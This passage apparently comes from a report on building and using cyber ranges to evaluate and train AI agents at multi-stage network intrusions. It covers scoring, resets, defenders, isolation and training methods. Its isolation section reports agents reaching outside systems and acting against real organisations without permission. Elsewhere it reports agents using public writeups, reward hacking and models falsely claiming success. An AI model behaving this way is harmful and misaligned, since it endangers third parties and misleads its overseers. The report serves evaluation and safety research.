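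Zero Energy also has a single goal, the administrator's password, and an agent can take any route to it, even one that skips most of the network. In AgentCyberRange, every target left uncaptured lowers the score, even if the agent has already reached the most valuable machine. An agent with a low score there may therefore still have reached the one machine an attacker needed.

Time limits may matter even more. None of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy would have finished within AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit. GPT-5.5 used an average of 85 minutes and about 37 million tokens per network in AgentCyberRange, so it often stopped before its time was up. A longer limit might not have helped it much, but would probably help a model that can work productively for 15 hours. AgentCyberRange's published scores therefore aren't a reliable estimate of how the Astra models would perform in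 the same networks.

Decoys force an agent to choose where to look. The Last Ones probably requires less of that choice, because its designers arranged its weaknesses into a sequence. A range with no planted route should be even harder than one with decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this explanation, but they can't show whether the missing route or Zero Energy's stronger defences stopped the model. To find out, AISI would have to change one feature at a time, for example by planting a route in Zero Energy or adding defences to The Last Ones.

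The least-tested feature of cyber ranges is a defender who responds. The Last Ones has no defender, and Zero Energy's protections are automatic. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alarm system missed the agents, while a more advanced one detected their repeated attempts to take on other identities and some unexpected traffic. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at avoiding detection, with scores of 52% and 51%. A security team that reads its alerts has plenty of time to disconnect an agent that takes 15 hours and is easy to detect.

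## Why a realistic cyber range is hard to build

The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, while the CTF-Forge program can set up an old CTF challenge in half a second because the challenge already exists and runs on its own. The machines in a range affect one another, which makes every stage harder, from choosing the attack to keeping the finished network up to date.

### Choosing the attack

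The designer of a range has to decide what an intruder would want from the company and how each thing the intruder finds leads to the next. In The Last Ones, the intruder is after data in a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the range's 32 steps form nine milestones and include stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering a program. A single-bug task needs no such story, because the public record names the faulty program and its version, and the goal is to trigger the bug.

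Reports on real attacks are a natural source of scenarios, but they omit many details. *ARENA* (2026) points out that most of the software in public threat reports is listed without a version number, so choosing which systems to install can't be automated from a report alone, and an analyst has to supply the missing information.

Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped build AgentCyberRange. One of its networks has 15 machines, and the planned attack runs through five of them: a blog, a wiki, a code repository, a file manager and a server that builds software. If a builder changed the repository's password and forgot to update the copy in the wiki, every agent would get stuck at the repository, however skilled it was.

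### Making the machines work together

Two bugs that can each be exploited alone may not work in sequence. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) gives two reasons. First, exploiting one bug may not provide what the next attack requires. For example, a bug that only lets the attacker read files doesn't help if the next attack involves running commands. Second, the next attack may not work from the captured machine, because a firewall blocks a connection it needs or the machine lacks a necessary tool. A single-bug task avoids both problems because the agent attacks from a machine that the researchers have prepared.

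To measure how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues combined known vulnerabilities into three-machine attacks. They chose the vulnerabilities in four different ways and made 200 combinations with each.

| How they chose the vulnerabilities | Network started correctly | Attack worked from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By published descriptions | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| By what each attack requires and provides | 94.0% | 43.5% |
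| By the same, plus known technical requirements | 95.0% | 60.0% |

Getting the machines to start was easier than making sure an attack would work. Even with the most careful method, the researchers' agent could not complete any attack on 70 of the 190 networks that started correctly.

The choice of operating systems is another compromise. AgentCyberRange consists of Linux containers, which are light enough to run in large numbers because they share the core of one operating system. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single server with 247 gigabytes of memory. But Linux containers can't reproduce a Windows domain, the centrally managed group of computers and accounts that many companies rely on. Liu and colleagues say they don't test attacks on Windows domains.

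Full virtual machines can run Windows, but they use more memory. At 8 gigabytes each, 20 of them would need 160 gigabytes, so the same server would have room for only one copy of the range. They can also conflict with the software inside them. According to Help Net Security, the Windows protection that AISI turned off in Zero Energy relies on virtualisation and didn't work well inside virtual machines.

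### Ordinary data and harmless machines

Most computers in a company are of no use to an intruder, so a realistic range needs such machines too. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of adding them by placing the same attacks in networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. Between the smallest and largest networks, the success rates of the four models fell by about 10 percentage points. The number of actions rose by between 51% and 74%, and the time rose by between 71% and 84%.

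Harmless machines therefore mostly slowed the agents down. However, the agents in this comparison knew which services to attack and which known flaws those services had. Without that information, the extra machines might have lowered success rates more.

Adding machines to a cyber range is easy, but giving them believable contents is harder. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) describes a system for generating cyber exercises, which creates background traffic from bytes that resemble text, images, audio or video. This traffic is exactly repeatable and keeps the network busy, but an intruder who intercepted it would learn nothing about the simulated company. Real staff leave behind emails, half-finished documents and old passwords, some useful to an intruder but most not. A builder who adds such material has to check that none of it reveals an unintended shortcut.

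### Routes nobody planned

A builder can show that a set of 20 separate puzzles works by running one solution check per puzzle, and a 21st puzzle adds one more check.

If the builder instead connects 20 machines in a network, an attacker might be able to go from any machine to any of the other 19. That makes 20 × 19 = 380 directed pairs of machines, each of which may allow a route the builder didn't plan, and a 21st machine would add 40 more. Each direction counts separately because a workstation may be able to log in to a server that can't log in to the workstation.

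An attacker's route can also pass through several machines. With 18 machines besides the entry point and the target, there are 18 possible routes with one stop, 306 with two and 4,896 with three. Most of these won't work, because a firewall blocks them or the attacker lacks a password, but the builder has to make sure of that.

Software can do part of this job. ScenarioForge tries a connection from the machine that should have access and from a sample of machines that shouldn't, and the network passes only if the permitted connection works and the forbidden ones fail. This test wouldn't reveal that two administrators use the same password, because the connection is permitted and only the password is a mistake.

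Expert review doesn't catch every flaw either. SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review it, but its router still let the models reach protected machines directly. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that one attack works on each of their networks, but they don't claim that no others do.

An unplanned route isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, because real attackers also take whichever route works. But it can make the score inaccurate if scoring depends on the planned route, as it does when checkpoints come from a single writeup. Estimates of how long the planned attack takes a human expert also don't apply to a different route. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may undercount valid alternative routes.

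### Deploying, resetting and checking a range

Once a range works, researchers have to run it many times under the same conditions. AgentCyberRange comes with a set of tools for this called CAGE. For each attempt, CAGE goes through these steps:

1. It creates a separate container for the agent and translates the task into the form that the agent's software expects.
2. It starts a fresh copy of the target network, waits until the machines are ready, and gives the agent the entry points.
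3. It records the agent's exchanges with the model, and whether the attempt ended normally, ran out of time or steps, or failed for a technical reason.
4. It checks the target machines for evidence of success.
5. It shuts the network down and removes what the attempt left behind.

A range is harder to reset than a single-bug task, where deleting one container is usually enough. In a range, an agent may have changed passwords, created accounts and left programs running on several machines. In RAND's tests of CTF challenges, one AI model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier. Without a clean reset, the second model's score partly measures the first model's work.

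The safest way to reset a range is to restore every machine to the same moment or to rebuild the whole network, because restoring machines one at a time can leave them inconsistent with each other. In a Windows domain, for example, each computer shares a password with the central server and changes it every 30 days by default. If a tester restores a computer to an older copy but not the server, the passwords may no longer match, and people may be unable to log in to that computer with their company accounts.

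CAGE checks whether an agent has taken over a machine by looking for a marker file, which the agent must write there under a set name. A marker in a folder that any user can write to shows ordinary access, while one in the administrator's folder shows full control. CAGE regularly inspects every machine for these files, so an agent can't get credit just by claiming success. But a marker shows only that the agent could write to the machine, and an agent that takes over a machine without leaving one gets no credit.

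For websites, CAGE checks both the effect of an attack and where it happened. In a database attack, for instance, the agent has to extract a random string that CAGE has hidden in the database. CAGE then checks whether the page the agent attacked matches the listed flaw, since a site may have several flaws of the same kind. CyberGym only has to run one input on a program before and after the repair.

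Technical faults can ruin an attempt even on a well-designed range. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports ten single-agent attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 at Dante, a 15-machine practice network from Hack The Box. Lost connections and frozen tools ended eight of them before the model had captured more than one of the 27 flags. Faults become more likely as attempts get longer and involve more machines.

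### Timing human experts

Researchers can time several people on a 15-minute puzzle and use the typical result, but doing this for a long attack takes far more skilled work. At AISI's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones, timing ten experts would take 200 hours and produce a single figure. The same experts couldn't be timed again because they would already know the route.

A range with no planted route is even harder to time. Its designers can't add up the likely times for each step, because they don't know what the steps are. They have to pay people to attack it, and some of those people may never get in.

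### Keeping the range secret and current

Published solutions are as much of a problem for ranges as for CTF challenges. In one attempt at the Dante range, a team of agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 19 flags. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rejected five of them because the agents had found public writeups.

A program can generate a new flag for each copy of a puzzle, as Random-Crypto does. In a range, keeping the attack route secret matters more than keeping the flags secret, and new flags don't hide the route. Changing the route may mean changing accounts, software and documents on several machines, then testing the whole attack again. This helps explain why AISI keeps The Last Ones private.

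Even a secret range becomes outdated. Zero Energy's machines had security updates only up to a point before September 2026. As researchers publish more flaws in those software versions, the range will become easier for later models, even though nothing in it has changed. AISI could install newer updates, but then it couldn't fairly compare new results with old ones. In a single-bug task, researchers keep the old version on purpose because the task depends on that bug.

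Ranges can also become unavailable. Balassone and colleagues ran their attack-and-defence matches on a Hack The Box service that the company has since discontinued, so nobody can repeat them on the original system.

Even a new and secret range may not stay difficult for long. A model solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, according to an AISI blog post quoted by The Jakarta Post. The strongest models already solve the range, but it is still useful for comparing others.

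### What commercial range builders claim

Some companies sell ready-made ranges. SpecterOps advertises that its *Cyber Ranges for AI* include dozens of scenarios based on attacks its staff have carried out for clients. The company says each scenario has a known route to the goal, and that it can build custom versions and host many copies at once. Hack The Box says it adds new targets to its AI Range platform every week.

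These are vendors' claims, and the SpecterOps datasheet doesn't give prices or building times. The claims suggest that a specialist company can spread the cost of a scenario over many customers, although a scenario is harder to keep secret when several AI developers use it. SpecterOps also says in the datasheet that long chains of attacks are "where current models struggle". The Zero Energy results, from a range that SpecterOps helped to build, have since made that claim out of date.

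*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which does not promote a range of its own, also calls the traditional method of building ranges slow and costly, because experts have to write scripts for the network, the services and the attack.

### Defenders who respond

AISI and RAND say that future tests should include active defenders. An agent in an undefended range can try hundreds of passwords and scan every machine without consequences, so its score doesn't show whether it could avoid detection. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. RAND adds that AI also helps defenders, which attack-only tests don't measure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security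 team.

RAND warns that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Human defenders would also have to work long hours, since twelve attempts as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy would take about 185 hours. By the last attempt, the defenders would know far more about the attacker than at the start.

AI defenders are cheaper, costing between about $1 and $63 per session in an experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in two test networks, each for 60 minutes, with and without AI defenders, and report one result for each arrangement.

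| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because in the larger network the defenders had blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A company couldn't do business that way. Attack-and-defence CTFs discourage this tactic by giving points for uptime, but here only flags counted.

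Starlog's *OpenRange* describes another remedy, an experimental project that adds simulated employees to the network. A defender who blocks every database query then also stops the finance department from working. But the builder has to write and test the employees too, and their behaviour shouldn't accidentally help the attacker or the defender.

The researchers also tested defenders in exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies governments and armed forces. On a company network, the attacker took over 45% fewer machines when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending than when nobody was. Against a smaller model, alias2-mini, it took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster but didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. (Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others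 for CYBER RANGES, so both companies have an interest in the results.)

The attacker's score therefore depends on which defender it faces. Suppose an attacker succeeds 80% of the time when the defender misses it and 10% of the time when the defender notices it. If the defender notices half of the attacks, the attacker succeeds 45% of the time overall. If a better defender notices three-quarters of them, the same attacker's success rate falls to 27.5%.

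To compare attackers over several years, testers would have to keep the same defender, with the same instructions and tools. Even then, a language model acting as the defender may respond differently each time, so testers would need more attempts to see how much of a difference in results came from the defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in upgrading the defender: if both sides improve as models do, the range won't become too easy and won't need a redesign. But the score then measures the balance between attack and defence, so a steady 50% could hide rapid progress on both sides. A tester who wants to know what a new model could do to an ordinary company would still need a fixed opponent.

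### Realism and isolation

Most company networks have an internet connection, which staff use for email and cloud services and attackers use to fetch tools and read documentation. A range without a connection leaves out this activity, but adding one lets an agent look up the solution or reach systems outside the test. Most single-bug tasks can avoid the problem because the program, tools and scoring can all run offline.

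Red Sky Alliance reports that in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' systems without permission. Some cases involved misconfigured evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another case, in which agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI says it deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

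Builders have to test a range's isolation as carefully as its planned attack. They should block outside traffic with equipment that no machine in the range can control. An instruction to stay inside the range isn't enough, and neither is a firewall that the agent might take over. Before each attempt, a program can try to reach an outside address from every machine and confirm that every connection fails. During the attempt, a separate system should watch for outgoing traffic and be able to stop the test. In AISI's case, the security team found the problem after noticing unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

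Builders can restore some of the realism by putting copies of software libraries, documentation and websites inside the range. These copies take work to make and keep up to date, and an agent may still fail because a page it needs is missing. But they also let testers study dangerous behaviour safely. In September 2026, AISI used simulations to measure how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. In October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

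### Ranges built by language models

The best reason to expect that ranges will soon be easier to build is that language models can now do much of the construction. In RangeFactory, AI agents first attack each vulnerable program separately and record what the attack requires and what access it gives the attacker. Other agents then combine these programs into networks. A final group of agents attempts the complete attack on each network, using the earlier records as instructions. The system keeps a network only if this attack succeeds.

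The system produced 1,840 candidate networks from 239 vulnerable programs and kept 1,148. Launching and first testing each candidate took 16.2 minutes on average, or about 26 minutes per network kept. That doesn't include the earlier work on the individual programs, which the system can reuse in many networks. Jiang and colleagues checked 150 of the finished networks and found that the original vulnerability still behaved correctly in 146.

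These networks are much simpler than Zero Energy. They contain 287 attacks, each repeated with four different amounts of background machinery. Every attack goes through three machines, one after another, using publicly known flaws in containers. Even so, the best model in the study, Kimi K3, completed just 15.4% of the attacks when given only the entry address and the goal. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the Astra models, which might complete the attacks easily.

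The method may also favour easy networks, because it rejects any that its own agent can't complete even with instructions. When Kimi K3 retried 150 of the rejected networks, it completed 12, so the system had rejected some that worked. The method is therefore a poor way to build a test that the strongest models would fail.

ScenarioForge shows how much a language model depends on the software around it. Acosta and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design 50 networks for an existing network emulator. The emulator could build four of them when the model got only a basic request, and 41 when it got examples and lists of permitted terms. When ScenarioForge supplied a catalogue of working parts and automatic repairs, the emulator built all 50 designs from GPT-5.6 Sol and all 50 from a smaller open-weight model. When the researchers started these networks, 47 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 46 of the smaller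 model's passed the checks on the first try.

*AgentCyTE* (2025) found that language models lack awareness of how systems depend on one another. A catalogue and automatic checks seem to make up for much of this, at least in small networks. Acosta and colleagues also deployed a separate set of 226 exercises, all of which passed every check. The exercises average about four objectives each, and the largest has 27 machines.

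Just over half of the objectives are based on real vulnerabilities. For these, the checks confirm that the vulnerable service is running and ready, but they don't carry out the attack. The 70 RangeFactory networks that started correctly but had no completed attack are a good reason to require checks that do.

Neither project has shown that it can generate linked Windows domains, believable employees or a capable security team. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 records of attacks on their networks as possible training data, but haven't tested whether training on them improves a model.

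## Why training in a multi-stage environment is hard

AISI needs only ten attempts to test a model on The Last Ones, and it learns something even if all ten fail. Training a model in the same range would take thousands of attempts. Some would have to succeed, or the model would have nothing to learn from. The network would also have to keep changing, or the model might learn only that one network.

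### When almost every attempt fails

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026), a program that chose its actions at random in a small simulated network succeeded in 0.2% of its attempts. If an agent completes a range at the same rate, a batch of eight attempts contains at least one success 1.6% of the time (1 − 0.998⁸). GRPO, the algorithm that Muzsai and colleagues used on cryptography challenges, compares attempts within a batch, so the agent learns nothing from the other 98.4% of batches, in which every attempt fails. On average, it needs about 63 batches, or 500 attempts, to get one it can learn from. Larger batches don't help much. A batch of 128 contains a success 23% of the time but requires 16 times as many attempts.

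AI developers try to avoid training tasks that a model almost never completes. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training environments. Several wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

When success is rare, long attempts make training expensive. An attempt at an AISI range with 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus, so one with 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2 at the same price per token. At a 0.2% success rate, getting one batch that contains a success would cost on average about $1,100 with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $43,000 with 100 million.

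Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per training task. At public prices, that would pay for about 1,100 of the short attempts, with a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, or 28 of the long ones, with a 5% chance. Developers training their own models pay less than public prices, but each long attempt would still use 40 times as many tokens as a short one.

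Long attempts also slow training. If each update to the model had to wait for an attempt as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, 100 updates would take 64 days, no matter how many copies of the range were running.

Even a successful attempt doesn't show which actions mattered, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose an agent succeeds after running 400 commands, only 15 of which were necessary. In its usual form, GRPO makes all 400 more likely. If another attempt in the same batch fails at the last of 32 steps, GRPO makes that attempt's 31 good steps less likely. These errors tend to cancel out over many successes, but the agent has few successes to learn from.

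Other algorithms give less weight to later rewards by multiplying each reward by a discount factor once for every action before it. With a factor of 0.99, a reward ten actions away keeps 90% of its value, and one 500 actions away keeps 0.7%. *Mastermind* (2026) lists newer methods that assign credit to individual turns or search through a tree of possible continuations.

### Rewarding checkpoints

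One remedy is to reward the agent for reaching checkpoints as well as the final goal. A student project at Stanford University tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. The students built a network of four servers in containers, with real vulnerable software and several ways to break in. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other. A small separate neural network chose a machine and a tool, and the language model wrote the command.

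The table shows how often the attacker reached each stage, with and without training.

| Stage | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Stole login details | 5% | 71% |
| Ran commands on a target | 5% | 21% |
| Captured an ordinary user's flag | 2% | 21% |
| Captured an administrator's flag | 0% | 3% |

In its best attempt, the attacker stole login details from the database, used them to log in to another server, and gained administrator rights there. But most of the improvement came at the first checkpoint, and the rewards caused some of the trouble. A bonus for valid commands led the attacker to scan the same machines repeatedly, and a bonus for stealing login details led it to stop once it had stolen them. The students report that the attacker captured the administrator's flag only after they removed the bonus for stealing login details, although their final list of rewards still includes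 0.5 points for it.

The trained attacker's average reward was lower than the untrained model's. Scanning is safe but earns almost nothing, while attempts to break in often fail and lose points. Anyone who looked only at the average reward would have concluded that training had made the attacker worse.

The results come from a single training run. The 3% in the last row was one flag, so there were only 30 to 40 attempts in total. That flag came in the fourth of about 16 updates, when training had had little time to produce it. The students also didn't test the attacker on a different network, so part of what it learned may be where the passwords were stored on this one. They say fragile infrastructure prevented longer runs.

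Designers can make it harder to collect the same reward twice by giving each situation a value, Φ, that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. When the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and having a stolen password raises Φ from 0 to 0.5. The agent gets 0.5 when it steals the password, nothing for stealing it again, and −0.5 if it loses it. *Ask the Expert* (2026), a study of agents that defend networks, notes that under certain conditions this method doesn't change which behaviour is best, but that in practice designers still mostly use rules of thumb.

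The guarantee does not ensure that the agent will find the best behaviour. The agent can also steal the password, stop, and keep its 0.5 points unless the designers take them back at the end of the attempt. The Stanford project used a version of this method, with a language model estimating Φ, and still had to adjust its other rewards by hand.

### Easier tasks, later starts and expert examples

Another remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. As the model improves, it starts to solve some of the tasks it always failed, and the developer can drop tasks that the model solves about 70% of the time. Another interviewee said the tasks should build on common skills.

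This last condition is hard to meet in a network because practising each break-in separately doesn't teach the agent to connect them. Jiang and colleagues tested attack agents on three-machine routes and found that between 24.5% and 47.0% of the attempts that got into the first machine never completed the route. A curriculum of one-machine tasks wouldn't cover whatever went wrong in those attempts.

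Starting the agent partway through an attack keeps the later steps in their real setting. If a range has 32 equally hard steps, an agent that completes the whole range 0.2% of the time has about an 82% chance of success at each step. Starting with 24 steps already done, the same agent would complete the remaining eight 21% of the time, and 85% of batches of eight attempts would contain at least one success. The designers could then move the starting point to earlier steps as the agent improved.

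Making the starting point realistic is difficult. An agent placed at step 25 has only what the designers give it, whereas one that had done the first 24 steps itself would have notes, passwords and a rough map of the network, and might have broken something. If the designers give the agent exactly the password it needs, it never learns to find that password among useless files.

A model that imitates experts doesn't have to succeed by luck before it can learn, because every example already ends in success. Barber and Denain report that imitation is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but attempts are hard to score. The reverse is true of a 20-hour attack on a company network, because a program can check whether the attack worked, but an expert needs several days to produce each example.

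AI agents can produce examples more cheaply. Jiang and colleagues' attack records include successful runs by agents that had been given a working attack for each machine. As with CTF-Dojo's writeups, a model trained to imitate these runs would get few examples of an attacker searching for a working attack. Expert examples, similarly, contain few of the mistakes a weaker agent makes, so they rarely show how to recover from them.

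*Pentest-R1* (2025) tries to get around the rarity of success by training a model on expert walkthroughs before letting it learn from its own attempts in a working environment. The walkthroughs make success common enough for the model to learn from those attempts. The model still has to succeed sometimes on the new task, so a long attack would require very good walkthroughs or a starting point near the end of the attack.

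### Simulation and emulation

Training would be much cheaper if each attempt took a fraction of a second, as it can in a simulation. A simulation represents the network as a list of facts in memory. When the agent attacks a machine, the program checks whether the machine is reachable and has the flaw that the attack exploits, and if so, marks it as compromised. An emulation runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or in containers, and the attack has to work on them.

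Training is much faster in a simulator than in an emulated network. In *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023), the simulator ran 256 networks at once on two processor cores and completed about 41 million actions in 20 hours. If each action took five seconds in a single emulated network, the same training would take six and a half years. Running 256 emulated networks in parallel would cut that to nine days, but would require 2,560 virtual machines if each network had ten.

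Janisch and colleagues also built an emulator to test what agents had learned in the simulator. An agent trained in simulation broke into an emulated network and recovered the sensitive file in 17 steps. This was a single demonstration, but it shows that skills learned in simulation can transfer to an emulated network.

In *CybORG* (2021), Standen, Lucas and colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group trained 21 attack agents in a simulated network with two target machines. The agents earned small rewards for discoveries, moderate ones for access as an ordinary user, and a large one for full control of the second machine. All 21 learned to succeed in the simulator. The team then ran each one ten times in an emulated version of the network.

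The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66%. Almost half of them succeeded every time, and four never did. One agent that failed had relied on a detail that appeared only in the simulator, so it left out the step that would have routed its attack around the firewall. An emulator is useful for finding such errors, but Janisch and colleagues report that CybORG's emulator was never published and that its developers had stopped working on it.

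CybORG became a standard environment for training defenders. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, say that nobody uses the agents trained in it in real operations. They added actions such as installing security updates, and their version shows how easily a simulator can teach the wrong thing. Each attack on an updated machine weakens the update's protection. Real updates don't wear off this way, but an attacker trained in the simulator might learn to keep attacking an updated machine until the protection was gone.

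Cyberwheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is a newer environment with both a simulator and an emulator. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) describes its networks, which are easy to change, and its defender, which receives only the alerts that detection software might produce, including false alarms. Cyberwheel was also built for defenders, and its attacker originally followed a script, but Saika and colleagues have since used it to train attackers.

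A simulator can also leave out what an attacker most needs to learn. NASimEmu, for example, doesn't model stolen passwords. *ADPT-Sim*, a thesis from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, points out that simulators mostly represent machines and their flaws rather than accounts and reusable passwords. It adds these accounts and passwords to an existing simulator.

In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) automatically generated a simulator from an emulated network. Agents trained in the simulator then worked in the emulated network. But a follow-up, *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), describes the method as experimental and says that how to handle networks that change after training was still under investigation.

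Most of these agents choose from a short list of actions, such as "scan this machine". A language model writes actual commands, which this kind of simulator can't run. Training a language model therefore requires an emulated network, like the Stanford one, or a second model that makes up the commands' output, as in Cyber-Zero. But a language model starts with a lot of knowledge about hacking, so it should need far fewer attempts than an agent that begins by acting at random.

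### Agents that memorise the network

An agent that trains on a single network can do well by memorising it. If the database password never changes, the agent only has to learn the password. If the designers change the password before each attempt but leave it in the same file, the agent learns to open that file. To make the agent learn to search, the designers must also change where the password is stored, and probably the best route through the network.

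Janisch and colleagues criticise the common practice of training and testing agents on one fixed network. Their simulator shuffles the machines' addresses before each attempt and varies how many machines there are and what they run. They also compared an agent design that learned separate rules for each position in its list of machines with one that applied the same rules to every machine. Both did about equally well on the kinds of network they had trained on, but the second did better on networks with a different size and layout.

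Saika and colleagues tested a bigger change by moving attack agents from Cyberwheel to other simulators, translating each simulator's information and actions into a common format. An agent that won 99.1% of its attempts in Cyberwheel won 47.4% in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator. They then added a component to make the information from the two simulators look more alike to the agent. They report that this reduced the gap between the two scores by 70%, but only because the Cyberwheel score fell to 60.5%. The NetSecGame score also fell slightly, to 45.2%.

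The same component helped far more in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator that differs more from Cyberwheel. The agent won all 20 attempts with the component and none without it. Saika and colleagues leave full tests on emulated networks to later work, so their results mainly concern transfer between simplified models.

How well randomisation works depends on how varied the generated networks are. NASimEmu sets up each machine independently, although machines in a real office tend to resemble one another. C-CyberBattleSim, an extension of Microsoft's simulator, draws on data about the services and flaws found on real systems. Jiang and colleagues' networks use real vulnerable software, but they come from just five basic layouts, all with three tiers. A model trained on them might learn to always expect two more machines after the first.

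### What attack agents can take from a workshop on defence

Twenty-five experts from universities, companies and governments met online in November 2025 to discuss how to build environments for training agents that defend networks. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) turns their advice into guidelines. It divides the gap between training and reality into two parts: how well the environment imitates the machines, users and opponents, and how the designers turn the problem into observations, actions and rewards.

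Much of this applies to attackers too. The experts warned against "magic" observations, such as a complete list of compromised machines, which no real defender has. The equivalent for an attacker would be knowing how many machines are still undiscovered. The experts also warned that a defender trained against one scripted attacker becomes brittle. An attacker trained against no defender, or always against the same one, should have a similar weakness. Turn-taking is also unrealistic for both sides, since a real defender doesn't wait for the attacker to finish.

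The advice on rewards is harder to transfer from defenders to attackers. Hicks and colleagues prefer a few rewards tied to the real goal, because detailed ones encourage agents to exploit the scoring, as the Stanford attacker illustrates. But a defender begins each attempt with a healthy network and only has to keep it that way, while an attacker begins with nothing and may never reach its goal. Hicks and colleagues say that rare rewards have to be reachable, and suggest training on small networks before large ones.

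The advice to block impossible actions suits agents that choose from a list. It's less useful for a language model, which can write any command, and it could give an attacker hints. If the environment allows an attack only on machines where it would work, the list of allowed actions shows which machines are vulnerable.

The guidelines on testing apply to both attackers and defenders with little change. Researchers should train several agents from different random starting points and look at what the agents do as well as their average reward. Hicks and colleagues also recommend testing defenders against unfamiliar attackers and on unfamiliar networks. The equivalent test for attackers would use unfamiliar defenders and networks.

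### The market for training environments

Many developers buy some of their training environments. Barber and Denain report that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000, though it can occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put the price of a good copy of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack, at about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

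These prices are mostly for software and office tasks, and Barber and Denain don't give any for cyber ranges. A copy of a company network should cost more than a copy of one product, since it contains several products that have to work together. Buyers' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. One founder said checking for this takes "many many iterations".

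Some companies also sell records of attacks. Dreadnode's *Training integration* describes how customers can use the company's network attack records for imitation or reinforcement learning, or run live attempts instead.

ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026) summarises a talk by David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd. According to the summary, his team supplies up to 10,000 new environments a month to companies working on frontier models. Each environment is a container with one vulnerable application. An ordinary program scores the attempts, because language models consistently claimed success when they judged their own.

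A model can learn the wrong lesson even from a single application. Brumley's team found that programs almost always have several flaws, and that a model rewarded for finding any of them keeps finding the easiest. They therefore ask the model for every flaw it can find, and multiply the share of known flaws it found by the share of its submissions that were genuine. A model that found two of four known flaws, and made four submissions, three of them genuine, would score 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

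A network with several routes to the goal would create the same problem, because a model rewarded for reaching the goal would keep taking the easiest one. But asking for every route would take much more work, since the model might have to repeat most of a long attack for each one, and the builder would need a way to tell whether two attacks were really different.
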